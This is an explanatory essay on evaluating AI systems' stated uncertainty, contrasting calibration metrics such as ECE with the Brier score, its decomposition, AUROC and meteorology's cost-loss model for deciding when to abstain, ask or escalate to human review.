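# Judging AI uncertainty by its decision value rather than its calibration alone

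## What calibration measures and what it leaves out

An AI system can estimate the chance that each of its answers or actions is wrong. People use these estimates to decide what to check, and developers use them to decide when a system should hold back or hand over to a human. Researchers mostly grade the estimates by their calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a system is well calibrated, about 10% of the answers it gives a 10% chance of being wrong will turn out wrong. Meteorologists, who have published probabilities for decades, check calibration too, but they also measure how well forecasts separate dangerous days from safe ones and how much a particular user gains by acting on them.

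A small example shows why the extra measurements might matter. Two assistants answer the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 100 wrong. The constant assistant states a 10% risk of error for every answer. The flagging assistant marks 200 answers as risky and states a 20% risk for each, and it states a 1% risk for each of the other 800.

| Assistant and group | Answers | Stated risk | Wrong answers | Observed error rate |
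|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, all answers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| Flagging, flagged answers | 200 | 20% | 80 | 40% |
| Flagging, other answers | 800 | 1% | 20 | 2.5% |

The constant assistant is perfectly calibrated, but it is useless to someone who has time to check only 200 answers, because they would have to pick at random and would catch about 20 of the 100 errors. Checking the 200 answers that the flagging assistant marks would catch 80, even though that assistant is badly calibrated. Its errors are at least twice as frequent as it states, among both the flagged and the unflagged answers.

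The *event* is the bad outcome whose probability the system states, here a wrong answer. The *stated risk* is that probability, or one minus the system's confidence that it is right. The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the event happens, which is 10% for both assistants. Meteorologists call the base rate climatology. The constant assistant always states the base rate as its risk.

### Grading a stated risk

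A system is calibrated if, for every probability r that it uses, the event happens in a fraction r of the cases to which it assigns r. A system can meet this definition by using only one value of r. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan et al., 2026) points out that a constant predictor set at the average success rate is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which predictions are more likely to be right.

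Calibration is usually shown on a reliability diagram, which plots observed frequency against stated probability, with one point for each group of similar predictions. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal. With stated risk on the horizontal axis, the constant assistant has a single point, on the diagonal at 10%. The flagging assistant has two points, both above the diagonal, because it errs more often than it states. AI papers usually plot accuracy against confidence instead, which reverses the two sides of the diagonal. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that overconfident systems have points below the diagonal in these plots.

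Expected calibration error (ECE) compresses the diagram into one number. An evaluator sorts N predictions into groups by stated risk, takes the gap between average stated risk and observed event frequency in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting by group size:

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |r_k − f_k|

Here n_k is the number of predictions in group k, r_k is their average stated risk, and f_k is the share in which the event happened. The flagging assistant scores 0.2 × |0.20 − 0.40| + 0.8 × |0.01 − 0.025| = 0.052. The constant assistant scores 0, the best possible value. Using confidence and accuracy instead of risk and error gives the same results.

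ECE also depends on how many groups the evaluator makes and where the boundaries fall, and Lin and colleagues note that these choices can change which method ranks first. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence gets a deceptively good score when accuracy is high. A system that errs on 2% of answers and always states zero risk has an ECE of only 0.02, yet it gives no warning of any of its errors. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, stress that a good score for a whole benchmark may not hold for any part of it. For example, the constant assistant could be wrong on 3% of arithmetic questions and 30% of legal ones, in which case its 10% would be too high for the accountant and too low for the lawyer.

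The Brier score is calculated from individual cases, without grouping them. It is the average squared difference between the stated risk and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a forecaster expects its best score when it states the risk it believes. Someone who believes the risk is 10% and states r expects a score of 0.1(1 − r)² + 0.9r². This is 0.09 at r = 10% and 0.10 at either zero or 20%, so moving the stated risk in either direction worsens the expected score. The constant assistant scores 0.090 and the flagging assistant about 0.076. This reverses the ranking by ECE, because the Brier score depends on how well an assistant separates risky cases from safe ones as well as on calibration (a standard decomposition measures the two separately).

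In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of solving, and to give a probability for each. The team removed those that were already solved or incorrectly worded, leaving 87. The model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine problems, or 10.3%. Its expected calibration error was 0.513. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% on every problem would have scored.

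The model ranked the problems much better than it estimated their chances of being solved. Its AUROC was about 0.71, meaning that a randomly chosen solved problem had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, with ties counted as half, compared with 50% by chance. Four of the 17 problems rated at 75% or more were solved, as were five of the other 70. Nine successes are weak evidence for a ranking, especially since some of the problems shared a proof strategy. Still, a forecaster that gave every problem a 10.3% chance would beat the model on both ECE and Brier score, with zero and about 0.093 respectively, but would not help a mathematician choose where to start.

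### Where the numbers come from

The simplest way to get a confidence from a language model is to ask for one. This works on any model that returns text and takes almost no extra computation, but the number is itself generated text, and Lin and colleagues report that its calibration depends on the wording of the request. The numbers also tend to be round. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 91.4% of the reports from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), one model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words and in 80% when it had to give a number. Calibration varies among recent frontier models. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's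 GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the same test. On text-labelling tasks, *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) gives Anthropic's Opus 5 a median ECE of 0.066, so stated numbers are not always as overconfident as they were in the mathematics study.

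Another method is to ask the model the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 samples give the same answer, its confidence is 75%. The evaluator has to count meanings rather than strings, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are one answer. Matta and colleagues compared the approaches on 1,500 short factual questions, using an open 30-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family. Agreement among 16 samples had a calibration error of 0.251, against 0.778 for the stated number (they used a root-mean-square variant, which gives large gaps more weight than ECE does), and an AUROC of 0.825 against 0.559. This is a large advantage, but sampling takes many times the computation. The method also assumes that variation between samples reflects doubt, so a model that makes the same mistake every time will be rated fully confident. Agreement is even harder to define for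 actions, because two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls to an outside service may return different ones.

Researchers with access to a model's internal states can train a small classifier, usually called a probe, to estimate from those states the probability that the model's current answer is right. They train it on past answers marked right or wrong. Probes need little enough computation to run at every step of a long task, and the studies that Lin and colleagues review suggest that internal states hold information about reliability that doesn't appear in the model's text. Users of closed commercial models cannot apply the method, and Lin and colleagues found no study of whether a probe trained on factual questions still works when the model is using tools over many steps. Using a probe also doesn't settle which measurement to trust. *What LLM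 Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) observes that a probe can be well calibrated but unable to separate right answers from wrong ones, or can separate them well but be poorly calibrated.

### Murphy's three kinds of goodness

Meteorologists faced this problem in the nineteenth century. In 1884, Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts and reported that over 95% were correct. Tornadoes are so rare that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have scored higher. Murphy, a meteorologist who wrote a history of the affair, found that methods of checking forecasts had received little attention before 1880, although people had disputed the accuracy of British storm warnings since the 1860s. The disputes continued, and the official summary of *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972) describes arguments that "have raged" for as long as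 routine forecasts have existed.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separated three meanings of "good". *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of snow but announces 60% to be safe is inconsistent, whether or not it snows. *Quality* is the match between forecasts and what happened. This category includes calibration, ECE and the Brier score. *Value* is the benefit, economic or other, that decision makers get from using the forecast.

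The reason for keeping quality and value apart is that either can be high while the other is low. *Forecast verification*, a reference site that meteorologists maintain, gives the example of a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right and helps almost nobody. In the opposite case, a model predicts scattered thunderstorms in the right region but in the wrong spots. Standard measures mark it down heavily, though a forecaster writing the public bulletin may find it very useful. Fog at airports raises a harder point. A missed fog can be so expensive that deliberate over-forecasting pays, and squared-error scores such as Brier punish exactly that. (One could reply that the forecaster should state the honest probability and let the airport act on a low one, which would preserve consistency as well.)

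Murphy added that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value does not necessarily rise with quality when a single measure represents overall quality. Consistency, quality and value also require different evidence. Brooks and Doswell (1996), working from forecasts and observations, wrote that they could say nothing about consistency. Such records do not include what the forecaster privately thought. Assessing value requires records of what users did and how those actions turned out for them.

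### Three candidate answers

When errors are costly, then, which measurements justify trusting a system's stated risk?

In *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that calibration should become a primary target for both evaluating and training language models. They observe that right-or-wrong scoring rewards a guess over an admission of doubt, and that one misjudged decision in a long task can derail everything after it. Calibration is also convenient, because a calibrated 20% means the same to a nurse as to a lawyer, and each can act on it without the developer knowing anything about either. How far this position conflicts with Murphy's depends partly on what "calibration" means. Hu and colleagues use the term to include a model's estimate of how useful an action will be, checked against how useful it turns out to be, which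 is already close to what Murphy called value. Their argument is much harder to defend if calibration means a low expected calibration error (ECE).

The obvious fix is to apply a proper scoring rule to all cases. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, argues that uninformative models can minimise ECE because it is not a proper scoring rule, and that minimising it this way discards the case-by-case information that safety-critical uses need. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to grade the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 questions. The most accurate model did not score best, and two models beat the human tester. The benchmark describes its results as calibration, though the Brier score measures more than that. It also penalises a confident mistake about a film's release date as heavily as one about a drug dose, which is a weakness when some errors do more harm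 than others.

The remaining option is to judge uncertainty by its value to a stated user. Lin and colleagues argue for this using the example of AI agents. An agent may be as likely to open the wrong file as to email the wrong person, but only the first mistake is easy to undo, so the same stated risk should lead to different actions. The risk at which a precaution becomes worthwhile depends on the user's cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents. An evaluator using this approach has to specify the user and assign numbers to both the cost and the loss before scoring anything.

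## Stating the decision, its costs and its threshold

Meteorologists usually describe a forecast user by the simplest decision a forecast can inform, which is whether to take one precaution against one bad event. A typical user is a council deciding each evening whether to grit its roads. Gritting costs the same whether or not ice forms. Doing nothing is free if the roads stay clear but expensive if they freeze.

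| | Event happens | Event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

C is the cost of the precaution and L is the loss it prevents. The table assumes that the precaution always works and that C is smaller than L, since otherwise the precaution would never be worth taking.

Suppose the risk of the event is r. The precaution costs C for certain. Doing nothing costs L with probability r and zero otherwise, which averages rL. The precaution is cheaper when C is less than rL, that is, when

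r > C / L

If gritting costs £10,000 and a freeze on untreated roads costs £80,000 (invented figures), the cost-loss ratio is 0.125, and the council should grit whenever the risk of ice exceeds 12.5%. Over 100 nights with a 15% risk, it would spend £1 million on gritting, which would be unnecessary on about 85 of those nights. Not gritting would cost about £1.2 million. A bus company with the same forecast and a ratio of 0.4 should not take precautions on any of those nights.

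The derivation treats r as how often ice forms after such a forecast. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* derives the threshold for reliable forecasts and recommends giving users calibrated probabilities, so that each can compare the probability with their own cost-loss ratio. A forecaster who always states the base rate is also calibrated, but the council would then grit either every night or never.

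### Origins and measured ratios

Richardson traces the model to Anders Ångström, who wrote in 1922 about the effectiveness of weather warnings. Thompson (1952) and Thompson and Brier (1955) established it in the United States, and Glahn (2004) calls both papers landmarks. Murphy (1977) used the model to compare the value of probabilities, yes-or-no forecasts and the base rate.

Yes-or-no forecasts already contain a threshold. In *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, Carter (1972) pointed out that a forecaster who issues one such forecast to a whole community acts on some average cost-loss ratio. He assumed that forecasters predict whichever outcome they think more likely, which makes that ratio 0.5.

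Real users seem to have much lower ratios. Richardson collected estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. The gritting figure comes from *How to judge the quality and value of weather forecast products* (Thornes and Stephenson, 2001). All these users should act on events that probably won't happen, so a forecaster who warns only when the event is more likely than not would serve them badly. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) treats 1/10 as typical for users of weather warnings. But Richardson notes that few studies have applied the model to real financial decisions and that little is known about what most users stand to gain or lose.

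### Abstention penalties and escalation costs

AI researchers often write the same rule in different notation. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, deducts λ points for a wrong one and gives nothing for "I don't know". The expected score from answering with confidence p is p − λ(1 − p). This is above zero when p exceeds λ/(1 + λ), so the model should answer only at or above that confidence.

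We can turn this into a cost-loss table by counting the points lost relative to a right answer. Abstaining always loses 1 point. A wrong answer loses 1 + λ points, the point it failed to earn plus the penalty. So C is 1, L is 1 + λ, and the model should abstain when its stated risk of being wrong exceeds 1/(1 + λ).

Escalation to a human works the same way. Suppose a review costs c and always catches an error, while an uncaught error costs w. Releasing an answer with risk r then costs rw on average, so the user should escalate when r exceeds c/w. A penalty of λ therefore corresponds to an error that costs as much as 1 + λ reviews.

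| Penalty λ | Answer only at a confidence of at least | Cost-loss ratio | Reviews that one error is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 2 |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.1% | 11 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 0.99% | 101 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose printing the threshold in the test itself. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for mistakes, which makes the cost-loss ratio 1 − t. A target of 50% goes with a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% with a penalty of 9. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.)

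Like Hu and colleagues, they object that right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". With no penalty, λ is zero and the cost-loss ratio is 1, so a wrong answer is no worse than a blank and the best strategy is always to guess. Asking a model in words to hold back does not fix a threshold either. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to respond only if it knew, and got a different wrong date on each of three attempts. A model could read "if you know" as 51% or as 99%. (Whether models obey a threshold once someone states it is a separate, empirical question.)

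The rule also appears in work on voice assistants, where the precaution is a question to the user. Latif, Sandu and colleagues (2026), in *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers*, compare acting on a command at once with asking first. Let a correct action be worth G, a wrong one cost C(a), which depends on the action a, and a question cost the user effort κ. If the question always settles the matter, the assistant should ask when its risk of being wrong exceeds

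κ / (G + C(a))

With G = 1 and κ = 0.3, an easily reversed action with C(a) = 1 requires at least 85% confidence, while an irreversible one with C(a) = 10 requires 97%. An assistant that is 90% sure of what it heard could read out the weather but should check before placing an order.

### Two systems and one decision

The two assistants compared earlier serve as a running example, with one number changed. Each system gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong, and the user decides whether to review or release each answer. System A is the constant assistant. System B is the flagging assistant, but it states a 60% risk instead of 20% for the same 200 flagged answers.

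| System and group | Answers | Stated risk | Wrong answers | Observed error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, all answers | 1,000 | 10% | 100 | 10% |
| B, flagged answers | 200 | 60% | 80 | 40% |
| B, other answers | 800 | 1% | 20 | 2.5% |

The change leaves System B's calibration error at 0.052 and its Brier score at about 0.076, because 60% is as far above the observed 40% as 20% was below it. Neither score shows whether an error in the stated probability helps or hurts a particular user. A user with a ratio of 0.3 would have released the flagged answers at a stated 20% but will review them at 60%, which is the better choice. A user with a ratio of 0.5 will also switch to reviewing them, which is the worse choice because a 40% chance of error is too low to justify a review at that ratio.

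We calculated these results by applying the three penalties above to both systems. We treated the systems' stated risks as accurate and assumed that a review catches every error.

| Penalty λ | Reviews with A | Errors released with A | Reviews with B | Errors released with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 20 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 200 | 20 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

With λ = 1, an error is only as bad as two reviews. System B's user does 200 reviews to prevent 80 errors, which are equivalent to 160 reviews, and would have done better to release everything. With λ = 10, System A's stated 10% is just above the 9.1% threshold, so its user reviews all 1,000 answers. System B's user reviews only 200 and lets 20 errors through, for a total loss equivalent to 420 reviews. With λ = 100, even System B's 1% is just above the threshold, so both users review everything.

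### Who sets the costs

Whoever pays for a precaution is often not the one who suffers the loss. A clinic pays for the time its staff spend checking an AI system's prescriptions, but a wrong prescription harms the patient first. A clinic that counted only its own expenses would set the ratio of cost to loss too high and check too little.

In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians who can prescribe about AI agents that would issue prescriptions without a clinician reviewing each one. (Utah is piloting such a system to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs.) The survey described a mechanism that halts the agent and sends the case to a clinician whenever the agent's calibrated confidence falls below a threshold. Of the respondents, 67.4% would not permit AI prescribing without it. No single option for who should set the threshold won a majority. Regulators,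 independent clinical boards and similar bodies together drew 59.5%, and AI companies drew 5.3%.

The respondents also rated the safety of two agents against one that never escalates, on a five-point scale from much worse to much better. An agent with calibrated escalation averaged 3.71 and one with uncalibrated escalation averaged 2.06, so clinicians apparently consider uncalibrated escalation less safe than none. However, they were judging hypothetical systems, and most of them came from one university-associated hospital system.

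Kalai and colleagues doubt that test designers can base penalties on real harms, because the harms depend on the problem, the application and the users. They would rather state a threshold openly, even an arbitrary or random one, so that every developer knows the rules and graders can apply them objectively. This makes sense for a general benchmark, whose designers have no particular user in mind. But a hospital buying a prescribing system knows its drugs, its patients and what an hour of a pharmacist's time costs, and an arbitrary threshold would make no use of that knowledge.

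Carter's study contains an early example of valuing forecasts with help from their users. An aeronautics professor consulted private, business and commercial aircraft operators to value forecasts of cloud height and visibility at airports, and scored each combination of forecast and weather from zero to one. The scores were averages over varied operations, and Carter expected individual operators to adjust them.

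### Harms that resist pricing

The model does not have to use money, which matters because many people will object to weighing a patient's death against a pharmacist's hourly rate. Richardson replaces money with utility, a number for how much a user prefers one outcome to another, and shows that the same results hold. He gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. The user then considers a hypothetical choice between taking the precaution and gambling on the event not happening. Their threshold is the risk at which they have no preference between the two, and they don't need to be able to name C or L to find it.

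This makes the question easier to ask, but it may still be hard to answer. Few people have reliable intuitions about whether they would accept a 1 in 500 chance of a poisoning but not 1 in 200, and the person answering may not be the person at risk. Latif and colleagues observe that designers often know costs only in words such as "hard to undo". But any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody chose one. A clinic that escalates at a stated risk of 5% is acting as if one error were as bad as 20 reviews, whatever its managers think about pricing harm. Writing the ratio down at least lets patients and staff dispute it.

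### More than two actions

An AI agent can often do more than act or hold back. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) studies robots that can execute an instruction, ask about it or refuse it. An instruction may be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe. Each pairing of action and condition has its own loss, and the robot picks the action with the lowest expected loss. The loss is 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. Derner describes these values as a preference rather than an estimate.

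If an instruction must be either clear or unsafe, and p is the probability that it is clear, executing costs 20(1 − p) on average and asking costs p + 2(1 − p). Executing has the lower expected cost when p exceeds 18/19, or about 95%. The robot should refuse when p is below 40% and ask in between. If the instruction must instead be either clear or ambiguous, the robot may execute when p is above 5/6, or about 83%, and should never refuse. A single probability of being wrong is therefore not enough to choose an action, since the robot may execute at a 10% risk of ambiguity but should ask at a 10% risk of injury.

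On household instructions, Derner's method cut the average loss to 0.28 per instruction, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three alternatives, one of which gave the model the costs. It executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions. The comparison favours Derner's method to some extent, because it was designed to minimise losses under the same table used to score the results, but the alternative that included the costs made much less effective use of them.

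### Precautions that only partly work

Reviewers miss some errors, which Richardson accounts for by dividing the cost of the precaution by the part of the loss it can prevent. If a review costs a tenth as much as an error but catches only 80% of errors, the threshold rises from 10% to 12.5%.

Reviewers can also make right answers wrong. If the same reviewer does this to 5% of right answers, Richardson's general formula puts the threshold at (0.10 + 0.05)/(0.80 + 0.05), or about 18%. Even free reviews would do more harm than good when the risk of error is below about 6%. This reviewer should not check System B's 800 unflagged answers, because doing so would fix about 16 errors and introduce about 39.

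Questions to a user can fail too. In the voice-assistant example, if one question in five got no useful reply and the lack of a reply did no further harm, the assistant would need about 95.5% confidence to take the irreversible action, instead of 97%. The threshold drops only slightly because a wrong irreversible action does so much harm that even an unreliable question is usually worth asking.

### Users who fear large losses

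The C/L rule minimises average expense over many decisions, which suits a user who can absorb a run of losses. Carter noted that an operator with little capital might not survive such a run and so would do better to protect more often than the rule requires. Richardson expects most users to be averse to risk in this way, so their thresholds should be lower than C/L.

Stephenson calculated the size of the effect for a month of daily warnings, with a freezing day once in 30 days on average and a ratio of 1/10. A user minimising the average total loss would accept false alarms on 8% of the days that stay above freezing. A user minimising an extreme total that losses would rarely exceed would accept them on 23% of those days. The calculation assumes that the days are independent, and Stephenson warns that runs of bad days spread the totals further and make extreme losses harder to avoid. The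 same concern applies to an AI system that repeats the same mistake in hundreds of similar cases.

### Decisions that affect each other

When review time is limited, whether to review one answer depends on the risks of the others. System B's user with λ = 100 wants to review all 1,000 answers. If there is time for only 200, the sensible policy is to start with the highest stated risks and stop when time runs out. The cutoff then depends on the available staff as well as on C/L, and the choice of answers depends only on how their stated risks rank. If System B's stated risks were 3% and 2% instead of 60% and 1%, the reviewer would still check the same 200 answers.

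The size of the numbers still matters to whoever sets the budget. System B's stated 1% risk implies eight errors among the 800 unchecked answers, but there are 20. If one error counts as much as 101 reviews, a manager who believed the stated risk would estimate the remaining harm as equal to about 800 reviews, when it is equal to about 2,000. That manager might hire too few reviewers or keep running a system that should be switched off.

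False alarms can also make people less likely to act on later warnings. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, Roulston and Smith modify the cost-loss model so that users comply less often as false alarms become more common. The best threshold for issuing a warning then depends on its effect on compliance as well as on the cost and loss of the decision. A reviewer who has found nothing wrong in the last 50 escalated answers may well read the next one less carefully.

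### Using a range of ratios

With this many complications, a range is often easier to defend than a single exact ratio. Suppose a committee cannot agree exactly how bad a wrong answer is but accepts that the harm is equivalent to between 12 and 30 reviews. The ratio then lies between about 3.3% and 8.3%. Throughout that range, System A's user reviews everything and System B's user reviews the 200 flagged answers, so the committee can compare the systems without agreeing on an exact ratio. Derner also tests ten further loss tables, some of which vary the loss from executing an unsafe instruction between 5 and 100. With the other losses unchanged, increasing that loss from 5 to 100 raises the confidence needed to execute, when the alternative is that the instruction is unsafe, from 75% to about 99%.

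A wider range may not settle the choice. If the committee estimates that an error is worth between 5 and 500 reviews, the ratio could be anywhere from 20% to 0.2%. System B's user would release the 800 unflagged answers at 20% and review them at 0.2%. The committee can still choose without an exact figure by deciding whether an error is worth more or less than the break-even number of reviews. That number is 100 based on System B's stated 1%, and 40 based on the 2.5% of those answers that are actually wrong.

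## Measuring reliability and resolution separately

In 1973 Murphy showed that the Brier score splits into three parts, which let an evaluator see how much of a score comes from calibration and how much from telling risky cases apart from safe ones:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate the parts, put all cases with the same stated risk into one group. Group k has n_k of the N cases, a stated risk of r_k and an observed event frequency of f_k. The base rate is b. Then

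reliability = Σ (n_k / N) × (r_k − f_k)²

resolution = Σ (n_k / N) × (f_k − b)²

uncertainty = b(1 − b)

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between the stated risk and the observed frequency. Despite its name, it measures error, so lower is better and a calibrated system scores zero. ECE uses the same gaps without squaring them. *Resolution* is the average squared distance between each group's event frequency and the base rate. Higher is better, and it is zero when the event is equally common in every group. *Uncertainty* is the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the base rate, and resolution can never exceed it. It depends only on the cases, not on the system, and is largest, at 0.25, when the base rate is 50%.

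### Why the parts add up

Consider one group with stated risk r and observed frequency f. The event happens in a fraction f of the cases, each with a squared error of (1 − r)². It does not happen in the rest, each with a squared error of r². The group's average is

f(1 − r)² + (1 − f)r² = (r − f)² + f(1 − f)

For System B's flagged answers, with a stated risk of 60% and an error rate of 40%, (r − f)² + f(1 − f) = 0.04 + 0.24 = 0.28. The average of (r − f)² over all groups is reliability. The second term, f(1 − f), is the variance of the outcomes inside the group, which remains even when the stated risk matches the observed frequency. The variance of all the outcomes, b(1 − b), is uncertainty, and it equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance between them. The variance between groups is resolution, so the average variance inside groups is uncertainty minus resolution.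 *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) credits Sanders with an earlier version that had only two parts, reliability and the variance inside groups.

Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* derives the result more briefly than Murphy did, by scoring three forecasts on the same cases. The first is the forecast as issued, the second is relabelled so that each stated risk becomes the event frequency observed in its group, and the third states the base rate every time. For System B these score 0.0757, 0.0675 and 0.0900. Reliability is the issued score minus the relabelled score, or 0.0082, which is how much perfect relabelling would have lowered the system's score. Resolution is the base-rate score minus the relabelled score, or 0.0225, which is how far the relabelled forecast beats one that uses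 no information about individual answers.

### The two systems compared

| | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0900 |
| System B | 0.052 | 0.00818 | 0.0225 | 0.0900 | 0.0757 |

System A has the better ECE, but System B has the better Brier score. About 98% of System B's reliability error comes from the 200 flagged answers, because squaring gives their 20-point gap far more weight than the 1.5-point gap on the other 800.

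When two systems answer the same questions, the uncertainty term cancels out of the comparison. System B's Brier score is better by 0.0143, which is its gain in resolution (0.0225) minus its extra reliability error (0.0082). *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that forecast events traded on prediction markets, does the same subtraction with the market price in place of System A. The two parts show whether an agent beats the market by distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones better than the price does, or merely by stating better-calibrated probabilities.

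In the Brier score, 0.01 of extra resolution makes up for 0.01 of extra reliability error. This equal weighting comes from squaring the errors, whereas the value of resolution to a particular user depends on their cost-loss ratio. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005), in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems*, observe that forecast developers care most about resolution, since they can often correct poor reliability using past records but cannot add resolution that way.

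### Ranking without calibration

The area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUROC, measures only how well a system ranks its cases. The curve plots the share of wrong answers flagged against the share of right answers flagged as a user lowers the risk threshold for flagging. With System B, a threshold of 60% flags 80 of the 100 wrong answers and 120 of the 900 right ones, or 80% against 13%. A threshold of 1% flags everything. Connecting these points with straight lines gives an area of 0.833, which is the chance that a random wrong answer is ranked as riskier than a random right one. System A flags either everything or nothing, so its curve is the diagonal, with an area of 0.5.

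Changing a system's stated probabilities without changing their order leaves its ROC area unchanged. If System B stated 3% and 2% instead of 60% and 1%, its ROC area would still be 0.833 and its resolution would still be 0.0225. But its reliability error would rise to 0.0274 and its Brier score to 0.0949, which is worse than System A's. A user who reviews only cases with a stated risk above 10% would no longer review any.

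*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (Prati and Johari, 2026) shows another advantage of the ROC area, which is that it does not change with the base rate of errors. This holds provided that the distribution of scores among wrong answers and among right answers stays the same. The Brier score and its parts do not have this property.

The statistician David Hand objected to using the area to choose between systems. He showed that this amounts to averaging the cost of mistakes over a range of cost ratios, with weights that depend on the system's own scores, so each system is judged on a different mixture of users. In *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, Delong and Wüthrich (2026) extend the argument to predictions of quantities, such as those actuaries make, and recommend a generalised version of Murphy's resolution term instead. The objection seems right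 about costs, but the area can still be read more simply as the chance of ordering a random pair correctly.

Resolution also has a weakness, because it ignores whether the stated probabilities point in the right direction. Suppose a programming error swaps System B's labels, so that it states 1% for the 200 risky answers and 60% for the 800 safe ones. The groups don't change, so the resolution is still 0.0225. But the reliability error rises to 0.295, the Brier score rises to 0.362, and the ROC area falls to 0.167. In the extreme case Prati and Johari describe, a predictor that is always certain of the wrong outcome has the highest possible resolution and a reliability error of 1.

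It makes sense to call System B's information good, because someone who discovered the swap could reverse the labels and recover all of it. But a user who hasn't discovered the swap will review the wrong answers, and Toth and colleagues warn that acting on such forecasts at face value can do serious harm. An evaluator who reports resolution should therefore also report reliability or the ROC area.

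### An audit of three confidence signals

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, tested whether three common sources of confidence measure the same thing. They used five open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and six question sets covering popular facts, obscure facts, deliberately hard facts, school arithmetic, and easier and harder competition mathematics. Each of the 30 combinations of model and question set had 500 questions, of which they kept 100 for testing.

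For stated confidence, the model output one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", and the team converted each label to a fixed probability. For sampling agreement, they drew ten answers and measured how much the answers agreed in meaning. The third signal came from a probe that read the model's internal state before it began to answer. They trained this probe to predict whether the ten answers would disagree, not whether the answer was right.

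Ghosh and colleagues wrote down five hypotheses in advance, with rules for passing each one. Two failed, one had partial support, one had none, and one could not be tested because the only model without instruction training used essentially two of the five labels. One of the failed hypotheses was that sampling agreement would be best calibrated and stated confidence worst. On the pooled test questions, the ECEs were 0.043 for agreement, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, which are too close to rank.

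Those figures cover different questions for each signal, so the team also compared all three on the 842 test questions that had every signal. The models answered 28% of these correctly, which makes the uncertainty about 0.202. (The parts are the same whether an evaluator counts right answers or wrong ones.)

| Signal | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
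| Internal probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Ranking by ECE exactly reverses the ranking by Brier score. Sampling agreement has nearly twice the ECE of stated confidence, but it also has twice the resolution, and the gain of 0.032 in resolution is about five times the extra reliability error. These real data show the same contrast as Systems A and B. Ghosh and colleagues explain that stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed close to the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations that contributed questions, stated confidence never rose above 50%.

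Resolution was not among the five hypotheses, so this part of the study is less protected against selective reporting than the calibration test. The stated confidence in the table also seems to have been recalibrated separately for each combination of model and question set, and a low ECE after recalibration shows mainly that the recalibration worked. When the team asked for a number from 0 to 100 instead of a label, 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher, far above the models' accuracy.

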